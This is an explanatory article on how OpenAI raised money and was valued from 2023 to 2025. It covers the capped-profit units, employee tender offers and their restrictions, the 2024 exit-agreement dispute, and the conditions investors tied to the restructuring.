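# OpenAI's fundraising and valuation from 2023 to 2025

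## What did investors own, and what does a valuation of OpenAI mean?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it added a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit to raise money from investors. The reported price of the for-profit company rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $500 billion in October 2025. All of these prices date from before 28 October 2025, when OpenAI first issued ordinary shares. Investors who paid them bought a claim on the future profits of a company controlled by a nonprofit board, usually with a cap on how much they could receive.

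### The capped-profit structure

OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, created to raise money. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership run by the nonprofit. Investors and employees joined as limited partners, who share in the returns but do not manage the business. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors.

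Every investor signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. OpenAI also wrote that it hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had built safe artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do). It was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors then got less, or nothing. Investors therefore had no assurance of when, or whether, they would be paid.

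Any return to an investor was capped at a fixed multiple of the money put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the multiple was 100. TechCrunch explained at the time that $10 million invested in 2019 would reach the cap once it had returned $1 billion. OpenAI set that multiple for its first round only, though accounts of the company often apply it to all investors, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* does. OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor and expected the multiples to fall as its work advanced. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not in the first round.

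It is hard to establish how low the later caps went. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on a discussion forum, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". But press reports in 2023 described a rule change that would raise the 100-times cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would reach about 250 times after five years, and it may never limit investors' returns.

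### The economic waterfall and Microsoft's claim

The caps limited how much each holder could collect, but they didn't set the order in which holders were paid. Such an order is called a waterfall, and each claim in it is paid before money goes to the next. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest investors and employees first, Microsoft after them, and the nonprofit last, with whatever remains once the others have reached their caps. This order is probable at best, because Sacra, a private-company research firm, drew on only three sources and OpenAI kept the contracts private.

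Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's early money. In January 2023 it announced a new investment over several years, which the press put at about $10 billion, on top of roughly $3 billion since 2019. It bought a share of profits rather than ordinary stock. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment and 49% after that, up to a cap. The same reports put OpenAI's valuation at $29 billion, including the new money. Ten billion dollars is about a third of that valuation, which matches neither percentage, so even in the first deal of the period, the valuation did not show what share of profits the investor would get.

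An invented example shows why. Suppose three holders are paid in order, each in full before the next gets anything. The early investors can collect up to $10 billion, Microsoft can collect up to $100 billion, and the nonprofit gets the rest. If OpenAI pays out $50 billion over its life, the early investors get $10 billion, Microsoft gets $40 billion, and the nonprofit gets nothing. If OpenAI pays out ten times as much, $500 billion, the early investors still get only $10 billion, while Microsoft gets $100 billion and the nonprofit gets $390 billion, or 78% of the total.

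### Units and shares

Employees held what their contracts called profit participation units, and investors who bought from employees acquired the same units. Each unit entitled its holder to part of any profits OpenAI paid out, at a given place in the waterfall and up to a given cap. The press mostly called these units "shares", which is misleading because an ordinary share has no cap and usually lets its owner vote on who sits on the board, while a unit gave its holder no say over the nonprofit's directors. Holders also couldn't sell their units freely, since OpenAI (2025) treats any transfer without its written consent as void.

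The recapitalization of 28 October 2025 ended the capped-profit structure. All stockholders now share proportionally in any rise in the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI had called the old structure "complex" in May 2025, when it set out a plan to replace it. By then, investors in two funding rounds had made part of their deal conditional on such a change.

### How the deals set a price

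OpenAI sells new claims in a funding round and keeps the proceeds. In a tender offer, chosen investors buy existing units from current and former employees, so OpenAI receives none of the money, but the price still sets the new headline valuation.

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round received convertibles, which turn into shares once a stated event occurs. In this case, the event was the change of OpenAI's structure. Until that event, a convertible is closer to a loan than to a stake, and the valuation attached to it typically determines how many shares it will become.

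The table lists the main sales of claims on OpenAI from January 2023 to October 2025. Most of the earlier figures come from press reports.

| Date | Kind of deal | Amount | Valuation | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Investment by Microsoft for a share of profits | About $10 billion, over several years | About $29 billion | OpenAI |
| April 2023 | Tender offer to venture capital firms | About $300 million | $27–29 billion | Existing holders |
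| Early 2024 | Tender offer led by Thrive Capital | Not disclosed | About $86 billion | Employees |
| October 2024 | Funding round led by Thrive Capital, in convertibles | $6.6 billion | $157 billion, post-money | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | Tender offer to SoftBank | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion ($210 a unit) | Current and former employees |
| March 2025 | Funding round led by SoftBank | Up to $40 billion | $260 billion pre-money, $300 billion post-money | OpenAI, at several closings |
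| October 2025 | Tender offer to a group of investors | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Current and former employees |

Investors paid $6.6 billion to OpenAI in October 2024 and, coincidentally, the same amount to employees a year later. Tender offers, in which OpenAI itself raised nothing, account for $257 billion of the $471 billion rise in its headline valuation. That $257 billion came in two steps, to $86 billion and to $500 billion.

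### Two worked sums

A pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and a post-money valuation includes that money. In March 2025, the pre-money valuation was $260 billion and the new money was $40 billion, for a post-money valuation of $300 billion. The new investors' share is $40 billion divided by $300 billion, or about 13%. Newspapers usually print the post-money figure, which makes the company's growth look larger. The rise from $157 billion to $300 billion is 91%, but $40 billion of the increase is the new investors' cash. Without that cash, the rise is from $157 billion to $260 billion, or 66%.

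The $300 billion valuation also assumes that investors deliver the full $40 billion. If they had delivered $10 billion less, the same calculation would have given $290 billion. Investors' commitments to OpenAI can be conditional. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion from Amazon, out of the $122 billion promised in the early 2026 round, depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

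The other calculation starts with the price of one unit and relates it to the value of the whole company. SoftBank paid $210 a unit in late 2024, when OpenAI's valuation was $157 billion. Dividing $157 billion by $210 gives about 750 million units. This assumes that both figures rest on the same basis and that all of the $157 billion belonged to units like those the employees sold. Much of it did not, because Microsoft held a profit share, the investors of October 2024 held convertibles, and the nonprofit held the right to everything above the caps. The 750 million is best read as a conversion rate between the unit price and the headline valuation, not as a count of the units in OpenAI's books.

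Caps make the multiplication even less reliable. An investor who put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times can collect at most $1 billion, while one who put in the same amount with a cap of 6 times can collect at most $60 million. If OpenAI's expected profits grow twentyfold, the first claim may grow with them, but the second can't exceed six times the investment, so no single price can be right for both. The earliest backers may already have reached their cap. If they bought in at a valuation of $3 billion (a guess, since OpenAI published no figure for 2019), a price of $300 billion would have brought them to their 100-times cap, ignoring dilution from later investors. The rise to $500 billion would then have been worth nothing to them unless the cap had changed.

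Applying one unit's price to the whole company overstates the value of claims that are near their caps and may understate the value of the nonprofit's claim, which had no cap. *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) reported that some nonprofit specialists thought OpenAI would have to pay fair market value for any assets it moved out of the nonprofit, and that regulators might ask what control of the company was worth. The $157 billion valuation can't be used to work out either amount, because it does not divide the company's value among the claimants.

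Buyers in 2024 and 2025 also expected the restructuring to remove the caps, which gave them some reason to pay as though the caps did not exist. If they did, the prices of those years were partly prices for ordinary shares that OpenAI had not yet created. The highest valuation, $500 billion, came from the tender offer of October 2025, which covered only about 1.3% of that amount.

### Price against revenue

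Comparing OpenAI's valuation with its revenue gives a rough check on the price. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, so the $157 billion valuation that October was about 42 times the year's revenue. *OpenAI Closes $122 Billion Round at $852 Billion Valuation*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, gives 2025 revenue as $13.1 billion, close to the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI expected at the time of the October tender offer. The offer's $500 billion valuation was about 38 times that revenue. The valuation had slightly more than tripled in a year while revenue had grown three and a half times, so buyers in October 2025 paid a little less per dollar of revenue than buyers a year earlier.

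That is evidence against the idea that enthusiasm alone raised the price, though the multiple depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. The $300 billion valuation of March 2025 was 81 times 2024 revenue and 23 times 2025 revenue. Revenue is also the wrong measure for unit holders, because their payouts came from profits, and Particle.news reports that OpenAI was still making losses in 2026.

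### The price since 2025

OpenAI closed its next round at a valuation of $852 billion at the end of March 2026. In June it filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares on the stock market (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In November, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) described the first part of a further round, at a price below the $1.5 trillion that OpenAI had sought. OpenAI had raised $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC figure cited by 24/7 Wall St. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and the company expects to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). It appears not to have published a prospectus by early December 2026.

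## How did employees sell their shares, and who was allowed to?

Employees needed OpenAI's consent to sell their units, and usually had to wait for OpenAI to arrange a sale. In July 2025 OpenAI warned that this rule also covers indirect deals, such as selling a stake in a separate company that holds the units. A seller who breaks the rule may forfeit the units.

Tender offers were therefore almost the only way to get cash, and OpenAI decided when to hold them, who could take part and how much each person could sell. It told staff it would try to hold one about once a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). CNBC had seen internal documents that listed three tenders up to then. The first took place in mid-2021, before ChatGPT existed.

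### The sales of 2023 and early 2024

OpenAI began preparing the second tender in autumn 2022, while it was negotiating with Microsoft. The Information reported that investors bought employees' profit units at a price that implied a valuation of about $27 billion, at a time when the company had around 400 employees. TechCrunch put the valuation at $27 billion to $29 billion and the size of the sale at just over $300 million. Dixit (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI completes $300 million funding at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*, repeated those figures and listed Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Tiger Global and Thrive among the buyers.

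A month later Business Insider reported that the sale had come to $495 million, 65% more than the first figure (summarised in Mohamed, 2023, *OpenAI's Recent Share Sale For Employees Was 65% Larger Than Previously Reported*). Both figures may have been right when published. According to OpenAI's documents, this tender ran from April to June 2023, and former employees usually sold months after current ones, so a count made in April could have missed the later sales.

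By October 2023 OpenAI was discussing another tender at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the spring valuation (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares*). Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led the buyers. The deal was in its final stages when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected no sale, or a lower price. By the next night staff were working to bring Altman back, and the tender again looked likely to go ahead. Employees with units to sell had a financial reason to want Altman's return, though it is hard to know how much this influenced them.

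The sale closed by mid-February 2024, still at an $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The New York Times put the valuation at $80 billion or more.

### Three classes of seller

Until June 2024, how people could sell their shares depended on where they worked. Current employees sold first, and in at least two tenders they could sell up to $10 million each. Former employees waited months longer and could sell up to $2 million each in those tenders. Those who had joined a competitor could not take part in the tenders and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved in advance.

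OpenAI explained this in an internal document that CNBC obtained. Handling former staff separately, it said, avoided delays for current staff and let the company see how much current staff wanted to sell before agreeing terms for the rest. Its concern about competitors was that the law required it to give certain information to everyone in the same tender, which in earlier tenders had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its dealings with Microsoft.

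Neither the concern about competitors nor the wish to avoid delay explains why someone who had left OpenAI to teach or to retire could sell only a fifth as much as a current employee. The concern about competitors is reasonable, since a rival could use such information, but teachers and retirees don't work for rivals. Avoiding delay would justify having former employees sell later, but not limiting them to smaller sales.

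### The exit papers and the dispute of 2024

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a document waiving legal claims against the company. Anyone who refused would lose access to future tender offers, according to exit papers seen by CNBC. Those who signed still had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI" to sell.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had an agreement barring former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the units they had already earned. For many of them, this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

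Former employees found another threat in the documents of Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up to manage the tenders. One clause allowed the company to buy back a former employee's interest "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to its fair market value. Employees had told the US tax authorities, each time they received units, that the fair market value was $0, so some asked OpenAI whether it could take their units for nothing. Reporting $0 was ordinary, because a right to share only in future profits commonly counts as worthless for tax on the day someone receives it. But the clause did not specify who would work out the value years later, or how.

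These terms gave OpenAI several ways to punish a critic. It could cancel the critic's units, force their sale, or exclude the critic from every tender, leaving them with units that were valuable on paper but that they had no permitted way to sell. The power to exclude people from tenders did not depend on the ban on criticism, so it remained after OpenAI dropped that ban in late May. Around then, a former employee wrote to ask whether the company would ever use this power, and said that former staff needed to "feel safe from retaliation". OpenAI had not replied when CNBC published its report in June.

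OpenAI apologised and said it had never used these powers. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, it also promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from them, unless the promise was mutual. Altman said he had not known about the provisions and was embarrassed by them. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT-4o may have 5 new voices*. The signature makes his denial harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clauses.

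In June a spokesperson added that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. This may well be true, but former employees had also objected to lower limits on how much they could sell, later sale dates and OpenAI's freedom to exclude them. The threat of exclusion can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

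Lawyers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's conduct was. One told CNBC that there was a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit over its treatment of people at competitors, because American regulators had just voted to ban agreements that penalise workers for joining a rival. A federal court blocked the ban before it took effect. Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was playing hardball, but said that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over resales.

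Later in June OpenAI changed the rules, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. All sellers would have the same limit, and people at competitors could join the official tenders. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the forced buyback and to remove it from its documents. The only preference it kept for current employees was that they would sell first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. The new policy did not mention "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees give units to charity and claim a tax benefit.

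### SoftBank's purchases

OpenAI applied the new rules in its next tender, in late 2024, when the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of units at $210 each. According to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, about 400 current and former employees could sell, when OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff. Most staff could not take part because sellers had to have received their units more than two years earlier.

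Everyone could now sell up to $10 million, but OpenAI guaranteed that amount only to current employees. It guaranteed former employees $2 million, so each group's guarantee matched its old limit. OpenAI counted $2 billion of eligible units, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If holders had tried to sell all of them, former employees would have been left with the entire $400 million excess.

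The policy changed more for people at competitors. Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic, seemed to qualify. Under the earlier policy they could not have joined the official tender. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its staff took part.

SoftBank bought about $240 million more in shares from a small group of current and former employees, apparently in spring 2025, which brought employees' total sales since 2021 to nearly $3 billion, according to The Information. OpenAI never disclosed the size of the Thrive-led tender in early 2024, but that total limits how large it could have been. Subtracting the $495 million sold in 2023 and SoftBank's purchases of about $1.5 billion and $240 million leaves less than $800 million for the tenders of 2021 and early 2024 combined. The Thrive-led tender, which set the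 $86 billion valuation, therefore probably covered less than 1% of the company.

SoftBank then bought another $1 billion of employees' units at a $300 billion valuation. By the time *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported this in August, other employees were preparing to sell at a $500 billion valuation, with SoftBank again among the buyers. The earlier sale had a lower price because its negotiations had started earlier. Ignoring any new units issued in between, the people who sold at $300 billion received about 60% of what the same units sold for in October.

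### The sale of October 2025

OpenAI first planned to let employees sell about $6 billion of units at the $500 billion valuation. On 3 September it raised the amount to $10.3 billion and gave eligible holders until the end of the month to decide, according to CNBC's *OpenAI boosts size of secondary share sale to $10.3 billion* (2025). They sold $6.6 billion of units to Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer Investment Group, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the American fund manager T. Rowe Price.

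A two-year rule applied again, but reports describe it differently. Clark wrote that sellers must have worked at OpenAI for two years, while CNBC wrote that they must have held their units for more than two years. A long-serving employee with recent grants could have sold all their units under Clark's version, but only the older ones under CNBC's.

More than 600 people sold shares, and roughly 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by The Currency as *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The others received at most $8.3 million each on average.

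OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million that autumn because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which also drew on the Journal. Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day*, citing the same Journal article, reported that the company had said the old limit frustrated top researchers. Both may be true, since investors wanted to buy more and some researchers wanted to sell more.

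### Did the unsold units show confidence?

Holders left $3.7 billion of the authorised amount unsold. People inside OpenAI saw this as a vote of confidence in its future, according to a source in *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (Newsio, 2025), a copy of a CNBC report. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) cites an anonymous person familiar with the deal who was more cautious, saying only that the shortfall could mean employees were confident.

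The limits weaken this reading. The 75 people who sold $30 million each were not allowed to sell more, so their confidence can't be judged from what they kept. If each had been allowed and willing to sell another $49 million, they would have filled the entire gap. Some of them gave their remaining units to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that bring the donor a tax deduction and, as Tech Brew noted, avoid capital gains tax. People who donated units may think highly of the company, but they were not keeping those units in the hope of a higher price.

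Participation may also have been high. OpenAI had about 400 employees in spring 2023, and under either version of the rule, sellers had to have joined by about autumn 2023. The more than 600 sellers, even including people who had since left, must have been a large share of those who had joined by then. Employees who joined later could not sell, so the sale does not show what they thought of the price.

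Some holders below the limit probably chose to wait, and confidence is one likely reason. Others may have wanted to put off a tax bill or keep shares for a later tender. Separating these motives would require at least the number of eligible people and the amount each could have sold, but OpenAI has published neither. It also has not explained how it arrived at $10.3 billion. If that was the total everyone could sell within the limits, people held back $3.7 billion. If it was only a ceiling on the deal, the gap is much weaker evidence that they held back.

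### What a tender price can show

The buyers were well informed. Participants in earlier tenders had received financial data that the public never saw, so the price was more than an outsider's guess. The buyers also paid billions of dollars in cash. The $500 billion valuation does not look wildly high, because investors put new money into OpenAI at $852 billion within six months.

OpenAI chose the buyers, and several of them already owned part of the company. A high price makes new units more expensive for these investors, but it can also raise the reported value of their existing stakes. Suppose a fund holds a stake worth $5 billion at a $300 billion valuation and buys another $1 billion of units at a $500 billion valuation. If the company is really worth $300 billion, the fund has overpaid by $400 million. But if it values its old stake at the new price, it can report a gain of about $3.3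 billion. A careful fund would not overpay just to obtain this paper gain, but existing investors have less reason than new ones to bargain hard.

Clark reported that OpenAI also barred outside investors from selling in the 2025 tender. These included the earliest backers, who had the most reason to sell at $500 billion because their claims may already have been close to their caps. A market open to them might have settled on a lower price, or on a higher one, since the buyers apparently wanted more units than employees would sell.

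Tender prices also respond slowly to events. The $86 billion price of October 2023 was still in place four months later, although the board had fired and reinstated the chief executive in between. Some tenders hardly test the price. SoftBank's $210 a unit matched the valuation from the funding round two months earlier. In the August 2026 tender, OpenAI itself was the buyer, so no outside buyer had to agree to the price. It bought about $7 billion of units from employees at roughly the $852 billion valuation of its latest round, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

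Tender buyers had little direct leverage over OpenAI's structure, because their money went to employees. If a buyer had withdrawn, OpenAI would have had unhappy staff but no less cash for computing power. A source told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Boston, that SoftBank's 2024 tender had nothing to do with the possible restructuring. Investors had much more leverage over the structure in the funding rounds, where OpenAI itself needed the money.

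## What conditions did investors attach to the 2024 and 2025 rounds?

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. It needed the cash because it was losing more than $5 billion a year on revenue of about $3.6 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia*. Thrive Capital led the round with about $1.3 billion. Microsoft invested about $750 million, Tiger Global $350 million and Altimeter Capital at least $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation*. SoftBank invested $500 million and Nvidia $100 million, according to Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached*, which misprints dollars as pounds. These six investors supplied about half the money. Khosla Ventures, Fidelity and MGX also took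 part.

Thrive also had the option to invest another $1 billion in 2025 at the 2024 round's valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal. At the March 2025 pre-money valuation of $260 billion, that $1 billion would have bought a stake worth about $1.7 billion. It is unclear whether Thrive used the option.

### How the notes worked

The convertibles sold in this round were notes, a form of loan. If a fund paid $100 million, OpenAI would get the cash at once, and the fund would get a note that became shares if OpenAI changed its structure within two years, by about October 2026. At a valuation of $157 billion, $100 million buys about 0.064% of the company. If OpenAI did not change its structure in time, the fund would still hold a loan and could use whatever remedies the contract gave it.

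Reuters reported that OpenAI had to become a for-profit company that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled, and had to remove the cap on investors' returns. It is doubtful that the nonprofit had to give up control, because it kept control in the October 2025 restructuring, and Muppidi and Holmes reported in *What the OpenAI Restructuring Means* that backers' investments still became regular equity. Either the notes never required an end to nonprofit control, or the investors gave up that demand.

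### The penalty for missing the deadline

Press accounts of the penalty differ. A few days before the deal closed, one source said investors could ask for their money back after two years (Axios' *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit structure as it finalizes funding deal* (2024)). Reuters' sources said investors could either take back their capital or renegotiate the valuation. According to Computing, The Wall Street Journal reported that investors could withdraw the funding. The New York Times reported that the $6.6 billion would become debt, according to an article carried by Stuff, a South African technology site. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* said OpenAI would have to repay the whole sum plus 9% interest.

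Of these accounts, the New York Times account is the one known to rest on documents from the round. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the conditions in its latest rounds in a federal court filing. The filing was part of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had since started the rival company xAI. It said investors had insisted on a way out of certain funding commitments, or on "allowing redemption of invested funds with interest", if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI had a reason to stress the pressure it was under, because it was defending its restructuring plan against Musk. Still, it would have been reckless to misdescribe its own contracts to a court that could ask to see them.

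Most of the accounts are consistent. A note that does not convert is still a loan, so "debt", "money back" and "repayment with interest" probably describe the same outcome. Only Reuters mentioned a new price, which may have been a separate clause or what investors expected to get by threatening to demand repayment. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have had to repay everyone automatically, as Transformer implies, or only investors who asked, as OpenAI's wording suggests.

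At 9% a year, repaying all the investors after two years would have cost about $7.8 billion, roughly twice OpenAI's 2024 revenue. But unless OpenAI had done badly, most investors would have had good reason to extend the deadline instead of taking repayment. The fund in the example would have got back about $119 million, whereas its stake as shares would have been worth about $280 million at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, after dilution in the March round.

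### The dispute over funding rivals

OpenAI also set conditions for investors. They had to put in at least $250 million to see its financial documents, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Computing. Computing also wrote that investors had agreed not to fund Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (led by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever), Perplexity or Glean.

Musk made this claim part of his lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI was unlawfully cutting off its competitors' funding. Altman denied it under oath in February 2025 (Foretek, 2025, *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*). He said he had told no investor in the October 2024 round that they could invest only on that condition, and that as far as he knew, nobody else at OpenAI had either.

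On 4 March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Musk had relied on newspaper articles to show that the ban existed, and the judge called them "classic hearsay", according to Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). She also noted that xAI could not produce a statement from a single investor.

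That ruling was about the strength of Musk's evidence at an early stage, so it leaves open what OpenAI told investors. Altman's denial is also narrower than the press reports. He denied setting a condition, but OpenAI could have asked investors to stay away from rivals without making it one, and a fund that badly wanted to take part might have found even a polite request hard to refuse. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), apparently a copy of trial coverage, includes an undated message in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. The message is weak evidence about the 2024 round, because it also discusses a board member's involvement in another AI company, Inflection, and so may be considerably older.

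### SoftBank's terms in March 2025

The terms of the next round are much clearer, because SoftBank published them. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives a pre-money valuation of $260 billion and an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank planned to invest $30 billion of this itself and bring in co-investors for the other $10 billion.

OpenAI would receive the money at two closings, $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The second amount would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI's for-profit company did not complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in some circumstances that SoftBank did not specify.

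SoftBank's published condition concerned how OpenAI divided its profits. It did not mention the nonprofit's control of the company, although press reports suggested that control was at stake. CNBC's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion if for-profit conversion* (2025) described the requirement as becoming an independent for-profit company. *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025) cited a source who said OpenAI planned to make its for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit. OpenAI may well have planned this at the time, but SoftBank's published condition did not require it.

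SoftBank received "convertible interest rights" for its investment, which would become preferred shares in a new company once OpenAI met the condition. If that company went public, the preferred shares would become common stock. Until then, they would have a 1x liquidation preference. If someone bought OpenAI or it shut down, holders of preferred shares would get back what they had paid before common shareholders got anything.

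If a buyer paid only $100 billion for OpenAI after the March investors had put in their full $40 billion, the investors' stake of about 13% would be worth $13 billion as common stock. The preference would entitle them to $40 billion instead, if no other claim ranked equal to theirs or ahead of it. At any sale price above $300 billion, they would do better to convert to common stock and take their 13%, so the preference protected them only below that price. Employees' units became common shares in the recapitalization and had no such protection.

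### How much OpenAI stood to lose

CNBC reported that missing the deadline could cost OpenAI $10 billion. Under the terms SoftBank announced, the second closing would shrink by $20 billion, from $30 billion to $10 billion. The figures differ because co-investors' money would count towards the $30 billion if OpenAI met the condition. If it didn't, SoftBank would have to pay the $10 billion itself, and any money from co-investors would be added to that.

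The table uses the split of the first closing that SoftBank later reported.

| Who pays | If OpenAI met the condition | If OpenAI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, first closing | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Co-investors, first closing | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| SoftBank, second closing | $22.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Co-investors, second closing | $7.5 billion | Between nothing and $10 billion |
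| Total | $40 billion | $20 billion to $30 billion |

CNBC's source said SoftBank's share would fall from $30 billion to $20 billion and assumed that co-investors would contribute $10 billion regardless, for a total of $30 billion. The $20 billion figure counts the whole first closing as SoftBank's. Once SoftBank had passed on $2.5 billion of that closing, its share would have fallen to $17.5 billion. Ghaffary added that OpenAI could look for other investors to fill the gap.

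In May 2025, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reported that tens of billions of dollars depended on the restructuring. The $6.6 billion of notes from 2024 and the $10 billion to $20 billion at risk in the new round add up to between $16.6 billion and $26.6 billion.

### From the first closing to the last

SoftBank completed the first closing on 15 April 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Toward the ASI Era*. Ghaffary named Microsoft, Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive among the co-investors.

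News broke on 1 August that OpenAI had raised another $8.3 billion at the same $300 billion valuation. Smith (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* that Dragoneer Investment Group led with $2.8 billion, which made OpenAI roughly 10% of the firm's funds. Blackstone, TPG and T. Rowe Price joined for the first time. Investors had asked for five times the amount available, and some earlier backers were annoyed that OpenAI cut their allocations to make room for new investors.

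The reported $8.3 billion almost certainly came from the co-investors' part of the March deal, although it looked like a new round. On 4 August, SoftBank and OpenAI raised the maximum investment from $40 billion to $41 billion and reserved the extra $1 billion for co-investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026). This brought the co-investors' total to $11 billion. They had supplied $2.5 billion in April, which left $8.5 billion, very close to the reported amount.

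If the co-investors' money did not depend on the restructuring, OpenAI stood to lose only the $12.5 billion that SoftBank could hold back. It might have raised that much elsewhere. Investors had asked for about $41 billion, five times the $8.3 billion available, so roughly $33 billion of demand went unmet. Some of this demand was probably inflated, since investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to get less. The bidders presumably also expected the restructuring to go through.

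The condition had protected SoftBank from putting its full $30 billion into a company that still capped returns. But by October the share price looked cheap, and if OpenAI missed the condition, SoftBank could buy only $10 billion of new shares at the second closing. That month the two companies amended the agreement so that SoftBank could invest the full $22.5 billion whether or not OpenAI met the conditions. SoftBank's accounts do not give the day, so the amendment may have come before or after the recapitalization of 28 October.

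SoftBank paid the $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). This brought the round to $41 billion and SoftBank's stake to about 11%. About 10 percentage points of that stake came from the $30 billion it invested at the March price, and the rest came from its earlier investments and the shares it bought from employees.

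### What SoftBank's commitment was worth

SoftBank had fixed its price in March, so its commitment grew more valuable as OpenAI's valuation rose. At a post-money valuation of $300 billion, $22.5 billion buys 7.5% of the company. When employees sold their units at a $500 billion valuation in October, a 7.5% stake was worth $37.5 billion. On that basis, the right to invest was worth $15 billion.

This estimate assumes that the $500 billion valuation already included the shares OpenAI had yet to issue under the March deal. If it included none of the March investors' shares, it should be compared with the $260 billion pre-money valuation, and the right was worth up to about $21 billion. The estimate also treats SoftBank's preferred shares as equal in value to employees' units, though the liquidation preference probably made the preferred shares worth somewhat more.

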